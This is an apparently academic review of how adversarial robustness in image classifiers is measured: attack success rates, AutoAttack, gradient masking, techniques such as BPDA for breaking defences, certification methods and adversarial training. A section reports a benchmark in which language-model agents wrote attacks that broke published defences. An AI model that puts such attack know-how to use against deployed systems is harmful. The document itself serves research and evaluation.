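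Running an attack for more steps usually finds more adversarial examples, up to a point. A network in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) had 76.81% accuracy under one step of PGD, 44.83% under 40 steps and 39.43% under AutoAttack. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. *MemLoss* (2025) includes this check, and its network had 52.10% robust accuracy at both 500 and 1,000 steps, so that attack had stopped improving. A different attack might still do better.

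Adding restarts can raise the success rate only slightly while removing much of a model's apparent robustness. When Shirian and colleagues increased the number of restarts from one to five on an ordinary CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the success rate rose from 95.58% to 98.08%. The share of images on which the attack failed therefore fell from 4.42% to 1.92%, a drop of more than half.

Two programs for the same attack can also give very different results. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. A score of 100% means that an attack always matches the smallest change found by any attack in their tests. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts and the loss function. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a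 study of networks that read marks on ballots, reports that one network kept 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with an unlimited budget. A working attack should leave 0%, and the study attributes the difference to the usual cross-entropy loss.

An untargeted attack is never harder in principle than a targeted one, but Carlini and colleagues point out that targeting each wrong class in turn sometimes works better in practice. An untargeted search typically lowers the score of the right label, while a targeted search raises the score of a particular wrong label, so the two can follow different paths. AutoAttack includes targeted searches for this reason.

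For black-box attacks, the success rate should also be reported with a query limit. Dong and colleagues allowed 20,000 queries per image and recommend plotting accuracy against the number of queries. A network that is fooled only after 10,000 queries is harder to attack than one fooled after ten, even if both end at 0% accuracy. *AttackBench* counts every forward and backward pass instead of steps, because some attacks run the network once per step and others several times.

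### Combining several attacks

When researchers run several attacks with the same norm and budget, an image should count as robust only if all of them fail on it. In this invented example, three attacks each leave three of five images correctly labelled:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | yes |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | no |
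| 3 | right | wrong | right | no |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | no |
| 5 | right | right | wrong | no |

Accuracy is 60% under each attack, so the average is 60%, and so is the accuracy under the strongest single attack. But only image 1 survives all three, and the combined robust accuracy is 20%. In symbols, with a for an attack and a(x) for the image it produces,

combined robust accuracy = average over images of [ minimum over attacks of correct(a(x)) ],

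where correct is 1 for the right label and 0 for a wrong one. This can never exceed the accuracy under the strongest single attack, which in turn can never exceed the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image version, although they note that the strongest single attack often comes very close to it.

Averaging can do much more damage. Dong and colleagues measured the accuracy of eight CIFAR-10 networks under eleven untargeted ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255. They published the results attack by attack, and these are the averages and minimums for five of the networks:

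| Network | Clean accuracy | Average over 11 attacks | Strongest single attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, undefended | 92.6% | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| ADP, several networks trained to differ from each other | 94.1% | 38.8% | 2.4% |
| Convex, trained for provable robustness | 66.3% | 43.8% | 32.9% |
| RSE, with random noise and averaged predictions | 86.1% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| PGD-AT, trained on adversarial examples | 87.3% | 60.8% | 48.3% |

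The undefended network's accuracy averages 28.1% across the attacks, although several of them fool it on every image. Most of that average comes from four transfer attacks that work poorly, and adding weak attacks to the list can raise any such average. RSE has a higher average than Convex, but its accuracy under the strongest attack is more than nine points lower.

DEEPSEC also averaged over different norms. Carlini explained that its figure of 60% robustness would mean that an attacker who picks a norm at random, then a random attack for that norm, fails 60% of the time, but no real attacker would choose attacks this way.

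### Curves and medians

Each attack success rate applies to only one budget, so Dong and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget instead. One run of an attack that finds the smallest successful change to each image gives the whole curve. PGD needs a fixed budget, so the researcher must search for the smallest one that works on each image. If a budget of 8 steps succeeds and one of 4 fails, the researcher tries 6 next.

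Two networks' accuracy curves can cross as the attack budget grows, and a rate at a single budget can't show this. Dong and colleagues compared PGD-AT with TRADES, a network trained by another method that uses adversarial examples. TRADES had higher accuracy at a budget of 0.05 (about 13 steps out of 255) but lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38 steps). In the usual comparison at 8/255, TRADES would simply look better.

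Some papers summarize the curve by the median smallest change, which is the budget at which the attack has fooled the network on half of the images. If the attack fails on even one image, that image has no distance and the mean is undefined, but the median still exists as long as the attack succeeds on at least half of the images.

The median distance can also rank models differently from accuracy at a fixed budget. Under the basic iterative method, RSE has a median of 0.018 and Convex 0.016, so RSE looks more robust. But at 8/255, RSE keeps 23.5% accuracy and Convex 34.3%. The difference in clean accuracy probably explains much of this. Convex mislabels about a third of the images before any attack. If these count as distances of zero, the attack needs to fool Convex on only another sixth of the images to bring the total to half, compared with more than a third for RSE.

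### Checklists, and reading one reported rate

The best-known guide to such tests is still the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues. They advise researchers to report clean accuracy, state the attacker's goals, knowledge and limits, plot success rate against the attacker's budget, and list every setting of each attack. They also recommend releasing code and trained networks, and reporting distances instead of success rates for attacks that don't limit the size of the change. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. They warn against following the list mechanically and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient".

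Later papers offer ways to check some aspects of how attack success rates are calculated and reported. *Evaluating the Evaluators* describes a public ranking of attacks, based on tests of 102 implementations against nine networks. The ranking helps researchers choose an attack that works. *Auto-ART* (2026) grades published studies and records each one's statistical method, basis of comparison and code. A study gets the top mark for reproducibility only if its code, data and settings are all public.

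The table lists what a reader needs to interpret a reported rate, and how much of it three recent papers provide. Shirian and colleagues limit the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Their column describes their APGD attack on an undefended WideResNet-28-10.

| Item | Shirian and colleagues | Capelli and colleagues | John and Behmanush |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images counted in the success rate | 9,478, all initially correct | initially correct ones, number not given | not defined |
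| Clean accuracy | 94.78% | 77.00% for VGG16 | 92.44% for ResNet50 |
| Norm and budget | ℓ1, 4 | 8/255 for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks | norm not given, ε from 0.001 to 0.5 |
| Scale of the budget | 0–1, on the picture itself | 0–1, implied | not given |
| Attacker's goal | untargeted | untargeted | untargeted, implied |
| Steps and restarts | 100 steps, one restart | not given | not given |
| Sampling error | 95% Wilson intervals | not given | not given |

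Shirian and colleagues report a success rate of 96.91%, so a reader can work out that the attack left about 293 of the 10,000 test images correctly labelled. Capelli and colleagues define their success rate clearly, but it is hard to see how their single ε of 8/255 applies to all their attacks. As an ℓ2 limit, 8/255 is about a sixteenth of the usual 0.5, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner normally have no fixed limit. John and Behmanush give only the lowest and highest accuracy over their range of budgets, so readers cannot tell how accurate any of their networks was at 8/255.

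## Re-testing with stronger attacks, and guarantees by proof

Robust accuracy measured by an attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. A proof that no change within a given budget can alter the classifier's correct prediction for an image rules out every successful attack within that budget, including attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images with such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

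Few networks have both figures. One that does is the small five-layer network from the comparison of success rates. At 8/255, RobustBench lists a measured robust accuracy of 32.64% and a proved one of 32.24%. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, that works out as:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 5,527 |
| Right before the attack, wrong under it | 1,209 |
| Survived the attack, but without a proof | 40 |
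| Proved safe | 3,224 |

Only 40 images remain undecided. Most networks have no useful lower bound, so their reported robustness depends entirely on the strength of the attack.

### A VGG16 that survived one attack

In *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), William Brooks, Marelie Davel and Coenraad Mouton trained VGG16 to have large margins. An image's margin is its distance from the nearest decision boundary. A correctly classified image is safe from ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 if its ℓ∞ margin is larger than 8/255.

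The simpler of their two methods, from Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the margin R with a formula much like DeepFool's:

R ≈ (z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₁.

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_k is the highest score of any wrong class, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus λ × max(0, γ − R), which penalises every image whose estimated margin is below a target γ. To save computation, the method treats the denominator as a constant when calculating weight updates.

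The more complex method, DyART, makes four changes:

- It trains the network normally for a while before using margins at all (a "burn-in").
- It replaces the penalty with (1/α) × e^(−αR) for correctly classified images with R < γ, so the smallest margins cost the most.
- It searches for the nearest boundary point with an attack called FAB, using a smoothed version of the boundary to save time.
- It calculates how the margin changes with the weights, instead of holding part of the formula constant.

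Brooks and colleagues added most of these changes to the simple method in stages and also trained a network with full DyART. They tested every network at 8/255 with AutoAttack and with APGD-CE, the self-adjusting version of PGD run on the cross-entropy loss.

| Training | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
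| With burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| With burn-in and exponential penalty, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| The same, λ = 1,000 | 87.51% | 47.38% | 0% |
| With margins from FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| With FAB and the smoothed boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The network with λ = 1,000 is clearly the best under APGD-CE, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 0%. It loses less than two points of clean accuracy and keeps 47.38% under APGD-CE, 14 points more than DyART. DyART loses more than 16 points of clean accuracy, but its accuracy is only 0.28 points lower under AutoAttack than under APGD-CE. A second DyART network, chosen for its clean accuracy of 84.89%, keeps 18.77% under APGD-CE and 0.01% under AutoAttack.

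Brooks and colleagues probably made the problem worse by the way they chose their networks. For each method, they kept the network with the best clean accuracy and the one with the best accuracy under APGD-CE. Selecting for accuracy under APGD-CE favors anything that makes that attack fail, whether or not it makes the network robust.

The DyART study concludes that burn-in and heavier penalties on small margins help, but both conclusions rest on the APGD-CE column. In the AutoAttack column, only DyART stands out. The study suggests that DyART's more accurate margin gradients are responsible, but DyART is also the only version with all the changes, so the results can't show that the gradients made the difference.

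### How large scores can hide a weakness

Brooks and colleagues don't explain why the two attacks disagree so much, but the simple margin loss suggests a likely cause. Suppose "dog" leads "cat" by 2 and the denominator of the margin formula is 40, which gives a margin of 0.05. Multiplying all the network's scores by 100 raises the lead to 200 and the denominator to 4,000, so the margin is still 0.05 and the network is exactly as fragile as before.

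When training holds the denominator constant, a larger lead counts as a larger margin, so training keeps increasing the lead. A larger λ strengthens this effect. This is consistent with the rise from 27% to 47% under APGD-CE when λ increased from 25 to 1,000, although nobody has checked these networks' scores.

A very large lead disables an attack that uses cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss with respect to the scores is the list of class probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the right class's probability. At a lead of 200, each wrong class has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero and the probability of "dog" to 1, so every entry of the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no direction to move in.

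Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), also point to this problem. The remedy they describe is the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

If a classifier gives a dog picture scores of 9 for "dog", 7 for "cat" and 4 for "ship", the picture's DLR is −(9 − 7)/(9 − 4) = −0.4. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the DLR. It becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score, so an attacker tries to raise it.

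### The four parts of AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 as a test that needs no tuning. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it:

- APGD-CE starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. It catches networks that looked robust to PGD because somebody chose a bad step size.
- Targeted APGD makes the same kind of search with a DLR loss, aiming at one wrong class after another. It catches networks with inflated scores, and images for which lowering the right score does not lead to a wrong label.
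- Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to a given class. It does not try to maximise a loss within the budget, so it can succeed where the loss is a poor guide.
- Square Attack makes random changes and uses no gradients. It catches networks whose gradients are useless.

In the VGG16 study, one or more of the other three attacks must have found the adversarial examples that APGD-CE missed.

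The parts agree much more closely on a network that really is robust. Al-Najjar and Jelasity timed several of them on a WideResNet-28-10 with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) and 92.44% clean accuracy:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy left | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Untargeted APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Their hybrid attack | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
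| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

The hybrid starts with cross-entropy, which gives strong gradients early, then switches to DLR. It comes within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. APGD-CE is only three points off here, compared with 47 on the margin-trained VGG16. A researcher who had checked APGD-CE on networks like this WideResNet would have no reason to distrust it.

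Some researchers shorten AutoAttack to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB, which was ineffective against the networks it tested, and used fewer steps and a quarter of the test images. Its accuracies were about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. This is close enough for comparing similar networks, but an unusual defence needs at least the full AutoAttack.

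### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Inflated scores are one cause of gradient masking, in which gradient attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Another cause is a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding every pixel value to one of eight levels. A small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero, but a slightly larger change can move the value to the next level. Random steps can also mask gradients, because the gradient from one run may not apply to the next.

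Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, call masked or obfuscated gradients the most common reason why papers make incorrect claims of robustness. The usual warning signs are:

- A one-step attack does more damage than a many-step attack.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack.
- Accuracy does not fall when the attack gets more steps or a larger budget.
- Two losses give very different results in otherwise similar attacks.

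*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes most of these checks for a defended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Accuracy fell as the budget grew, 100 steps of PGD lowered accuracy more than 20 steps or FGSM did, and Square Attack was the weakest part of AutoAttack. These results make severe masking unlikely, but mild masking could pass all of these checks.

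A warning sign also does not identify the fault. In Shankar and colleagues' tests, Square Attack did more damage than PGD even though the networks had no defence. PGD probably did less damage because its step size was too small. Whatever the cause, the researcher has to fix the test before reporting a number.

*Auto-ART* automates some of this screening. One of its checks compares white-box and black-box results, using a threshold of 0.15 for the difference. A threshold this large suits a quick first check, but it would miss masking that changes accuracy by only a few points.

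### Training against a single step

A network can also acquire misleading gradients during training. Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every image needs several gradient calculations per round. FGSM needs only one, but training with it can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack and loses its robustness to other attacks, often suddenly.

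Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, trained WideResNet-28-10 networks on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and with their own modified version. These are averages over three runs:

| Budget | FGSM training, clean | FGSM training, AutoAttack | Modified training, clean | Modified training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.81% | 74.72% | 89.02% | 76.14% |
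| 4/255 | 87.86% | 61.58% | 85.71% | 62.12% |
| 8/255 | 84.89% | 0.00% | 79.81% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 80.23% | 0.00% | 71.12% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 74.61% | 0.00% | 58.43% | 25.89% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse between 4/255 and 8/255. It declines smoothly, and the collapsed networks have higher clean accuracy than the robust ones. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with FGSM at 6/255 collapsed too, with 48.55% clean accuracy but 0.08% under 50 steps of PGD.

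A network trained against FGSM can learn a curved loss surface on which it correctly classifies the single point FGSM tests for each image but still mislabels points closer to that image.

Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse to gradients that depend on only a few pixel values. They measure this with a participation ratio,

PR₁ = (sum of the absolute entries)² / (sum of the squared entries),

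which is roughly the number of entries that matter. For the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) it is 4, and for (10, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it is about 1.06. FGSM moves all four values by the same amount in both cases, so with the second gradient most of its movement is nearly wasted. PR₁ dropped sharply just as the networks collapsed.

The modified training is better evidence of cause than that timing, which would not establish it alone. When a gradient is concentrated in a few values, the modified training changes the norm used for the training step so that less of the movement goes to values that hardly matter. None of the networks trained this way collapsed, even after 200 rounds.

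PGD overestimated the robustness of even these networks. At 8/255, the modified version kept 51.31% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, nearly nine points more than under AutoAttack.

### Defences that later tests broke

Many published defences have failed when re-tested. In 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, traced the apparent success of a group of defences to masked gradients. For *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence. Carlini and colleagues count eight broken defences in the first paper, thirteen in the second, and over thirty peer-reviewed defences in total when other studies are included. The 2018 paper's summary gives seven rather than eight, one of them only partly broken.

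A main tool of the 2018 paper was backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defended network as it is, but when calculating gradients, replaces any step that has no useful gradient with a smooth substitute. For a step that rounds pixel values, the substitute can pass each value through unchanged.

BPDA is still useful against new defences. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added an operation to adversarially trained networks that replaces any internal value within a set threshold of its average with that average. If the average is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.1, then 0.55 becomes 0.5, while 0.65 stays the same. This was meant to remove small variations that an attacker could exploit but that the network hardly needs.

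The output is constant inside the threshold, so the gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues knew this would interfere with training, so they added the operation afterwards, but it also interferes with gradient attacks. They chose the threshold with the best measured robustness, which could favour a setting that hinders the attack.

RobustBench now lists stronger results for MeanSparse and several other defences. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the network each defence was built on:

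| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known attack | Network without the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE on WideResNet-70-16 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, DenseNet-121 | 18.50% | 7.40% | not listed |

Under AutoAttack, the first three additions all seem to improve robustness. Under the stronger attacks, each network's measured robustness is lower than it was without the addition. BPDA revealed the drop for MeanSparse. For the neural ODE, transferring adversarial examples made on the original network was enough.

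k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image can alter which values survive, so the gradient is a poor guide to what happens a short distance away. The lower figure came from one run of APGD-CE and 30 restarts of Square Attack. RobustBench also mentions a tailored attack that left a different k-Winners-Take-All network with just 0.16%.

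For 94 of the table's 99 entries, the best known result is within 0.13 points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for ordinary networks with adversarial training, and less so for networks with unusual components. However, many entries may not have been tested with a tailored attack, so agreement between the two results does not always mean that a second test confirmed AutoAttack's.

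### Attacks after AutoAttack

Better general-purpose attacks also continue to appear. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, argue that PGD often fails because it pursues the wrong goal. PGD lowers the probability of the right class, but a wrong label requires some other class to overtake it. They give an example with two altered versions of one image:

| | Right class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy loss | Result |
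|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | label unchanged |
| Version 2 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | wrong label |

Version 1 has the higher loss, so PGD would select it, but the network misclassifies only version 2. SDM first lowers the probability of the right class. In later stages it also lowers the probabilities of lower-ranked classes, which leaves more for the most probable wrong class.

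PGD failed to fool an adversarially trained VGG-19 on 202 CIFAR-10 images where a Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded. SDM failed on only 16 of these. On a ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255, 500 steps of PGD left 43.45% of test images correctly labelled, APGD left 42.72% and SDM left 41.21%. The paper describes SDM as the strongest attack at every budget, but APGD was slightly stronger on that network at budgets of 16/255 and above.

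They report that SDM alone is about as strong as AutoAttack, and that the two together are stronger than either alone. The gains on these networks are one or two points, much smaller than the drops in accuracy that followed gradient masking. This suggests that the measured accuracies of networks with adversarial training are only a little too high.

An attack's software can be a bigger problem than its method. Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in existing code while comparing attacks under equal limits on computation. They also note that many implementations return the last altered image, which may be worse than one found earlier. Their benchmark records the best image instead.

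### AI agents that break defences

Designing an attack for each new defence takes expert time, so Carlini, Rando and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. They collected 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a teaching course. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within the budget. It succeeds if accuracy falls below half the clean value.

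The researchers found 211 suitable papers with public code but could get the code to run for only 46. The rest failed mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions. Much of the literature on defences is therefore hard to re-test.

The best agent on real defences in March 2025 used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It worked through four steps, and these are the numbers of defences for which it completed each one:

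| Step | Defences, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defended classifier on an image | 31 |
| Obtain gradients through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The agent often got stuck on parts of the code with no gradient. When gradients existed but pointed in useless directions, it never found the right fix. It had the most trouble where human researchers do too. But for 20 defences it failed before calculating any gradient, so those failures are not evidence that the defences work.

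In the final version of the study, also from 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of the teaching ones. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real ones. Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably too low for current models. A successful attack in the benchmark does not always show that the original defence fails, because the researchers may have run a simplified version of it or used poor settings.

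### Proof by bound propagation

Bound propagation can show that an image is safe, which no attack can do, however strong. It calculates a range for every unit in the network, wide enough to contain the unit's output on any allowed version of the image.

Take a unit that computes 2a − 3b + 1, with inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.2 that an attacker can each shift by 0.1. The output is lowest when a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, which gives 0.9, and highest when a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, which gives 1.9. In general, for a layer with weights W and biases c, a range with centre m and half-width r becomes

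new centre = W × m + c, new half-width = |W| × r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU sets any negative end of the range to zero. The calculation repeats this through all the layers. If the lowest possible score for "dog" is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no allowed change can alter the label.

The ranges are usually too wide because the method doesn't track how units depend on each other. Suppose two units always have the same output, between 0.9 and 1.9. Their difference is always zero, but subtracting the ranges gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors build up from layer to layer, so a 16-layer network like VGG16 is much harder to certify than a small one. More precise methods track how each unit depends on the inputs, but they need more computation.

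An undefended VGG16 has a measured robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, so a stronger attack could not lower the figure and a proof could not guarantee any accuracy above it. For the DyART version, the attack result of 33.24% is only an upper bound, and without a proof the true robust accuracy could be far lower.

Researchers get useful guarantees by including the bounds in training, which narrows the network's ranges. The five-layer network with 32.24% certified accuracy was trained this way, and its clean accuracy was less than half that of an ordinary network. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 40% certified accuracy at 8/255, with a clean accuracy of about 55%. In its design, no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. If "dog" leads by more than 16/255, an attacker with a budget of 8/255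 can't overturn it.

The highest measured robust accuracy on RobustBench is 73.71%, far above these certified figures. But it was measured on a different and much larger network, for which nobody has a comparable proof, so we can't use the gap to work out how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses.

### Randomized smoothing

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a guarantee that works for networks of any size. The guarantee applies to a new classifier built around the original network. The new classifier makes many copies of the image with random noise added, runs the network on each, and returns the most frequent label.

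Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation σ for each pixel value, and the network answers "dog" with probability p. If an attacker moves the image by an ℓ2 distance of t, the probability of "dog" is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ),

where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This stays above one half, so "dog" remains the most frequent label, as long as t is smaller than

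R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

In practice nobody knows p exactly. Suppose σ = 0.25 and the network classifies 98,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as "dog". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.9786. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9786) is about 2.03, the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.03, or about 0.51, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 were classified as "dog", the lower limit on p would be 0.99993 and the radius 0.95. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also makes the pictures harder to classify. With σ = 0.25, the typical noise is already 64 steps on the 0–255 scale.

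Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from about 43% in the 2019 paper to about 65% in Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues' *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). The later method first cleans up each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. At nearly the same budget, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured 84.85% accuracy under attack for a WideResNet-70-16 that has no proven guarantee.

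The two kinds of guarantee cover different things:

| | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier covered | the network itself | the majority vote over noisy copies |
| Usual norm | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 |
| Certainty | complete, apart from rounding errors | at a stated confidence, such as 99.9% per image |
| Main cost | clean accuracy and limits on network design | many runs of the network per image |

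A radius of 0.5 in ℓ2 offers little protection against the usual ℓ∞ attacker, whose changes can have an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74.

A certificate also does not show that the label is right. It guarantees only that small changes to the picture will not alter the prediction, so if a network mistakes a truck for a ship, the wrong label may be certified too. Certified accuracy is measured on test images whose true labels are known, but the pictures a network classifies in use have no such labels.

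## Comparing networks: adversarial training, architecture and the cost in accuracy

Nearly every network that stays accurate under AutoAttack does so because of adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) note in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that all the competitive networks on RobustBench rely on it. This is partly because the leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or a search each time they classify an image, since tailored attacks have often broken such defences.

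### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training instead looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Researchers approximate the inner maximum with PGD. With the usual CIFAR-10 settings, one training step goes as follows:

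1. Draw a batch of labelled images, often 1,024 or 2,048.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten steps of PGD on each image, with a step size of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using their original labels.
4. Move each weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

The altered images are then out of date, because the weights have changed, so the next step needs new ones.

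A classifier with only two inputs shows why this helps. Its total is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights start at 1, and a positive total means "dog". A dog picture has a strong first value of 1 and a weak second value of 0.1, and the attacker may change each by 0.2. Here is one training step with the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 0.5:

| | Input used | New w₁ | New w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (1, 0.1) | 1.125 | 1.012 |
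| Adversarial training | (0.8, −0.1) | 1.133 | 0.983 |

Ordinary training raises both weights because both values are evidence for "dog". The attacker can reverse the sign of the second value but not the first, so adversarial training lowers the weight on the second. Over many steps, the classifier stops using signals that an attacker can reverse.

Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measure this computation in forward passes, each of which runs the network once on an image. An ordinary training step takes about 3, since the backward pass that updates the weights needs about twice as much computation as a forward pass. An adversarial step takes about 27, including 20 for the ten PGD steps.

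Their count includes TRADES, a loss that most recent networks use in step 3. TRADES is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus β times a penalty for any difference between the predictions for the unaltered and altered images. A larger β is supposed to raise robustness while lowering clean accuracy, but robustness does not always rise. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, raised β from 3 to 6 for a vision transformer. Clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.31% to 70.69%.

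Another difficulty is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images drops late in training even though the training loss is still falling and clean accuracy is stable. Huang and colleagues consider training on large amounts of synthetic images from diffusion models the most effective remedy so far.

### The RobustBench record

These are some of the strongest CIFAR-10 entries of their time on RobustBench, all at a budget of 8/255:

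| Year | Network | Training images beyond CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | real | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

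The 2018 network is by Mądry and colleagues, who introduced the PGD form of adversarial training, and the 2024 one is by Bartoldson and colleagues. (The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and width multiplier.) In six years, robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points and clean accuracy by 6.5 points. Better methods have improved both, even if there is a trade-off between them within a single training method.

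Bunzel pointed out in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest network dates from 2024. The leaderboard omits at least one later, higher result, from the largest transformer by Wu and colleagues, which reaches 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack. In 2026, Huang and colleagues added a training signal that pulls the classifier's internal representation of an altered image towards a diffusion model's representation of the original. They report that this improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

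Near the bottom of the table are four networks with high clean accuracy and almost no robustness:

| Defence | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks | WideResNet-34-10 | 93.79% | 0.26% |
| ClusTR | WideResNet-28-10 | 91.03% | 0.00% |
| Manifold Regularization | ResNet-18 | 90.84% | 1.35% |
| Restricting the Hidden Space | ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 0.28% |

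Unlike the standard network in last place, these four come from papers that proposed a defence. The first has slightly higher clean accuracy than the 2024 record holder, but under attack it labels 26 of the 10,000 test images correctly, compared with the record holder's 7,371. A clean accuracy of 94% and a published defence are both poor guides to how a network will do under attack.

### Architecture without adversarial training

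VGG16 is an old design, so one might hope that a newer architecture would be robust without any special training. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) gives figures for five convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a single configuration. The attack had a budget of 0.25, apparently in the ℓ2 norm, which would be half the usual limit:

| Network | Weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
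|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 14.7 million | 91.20% | 0.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | 93.20% | 2.84% |
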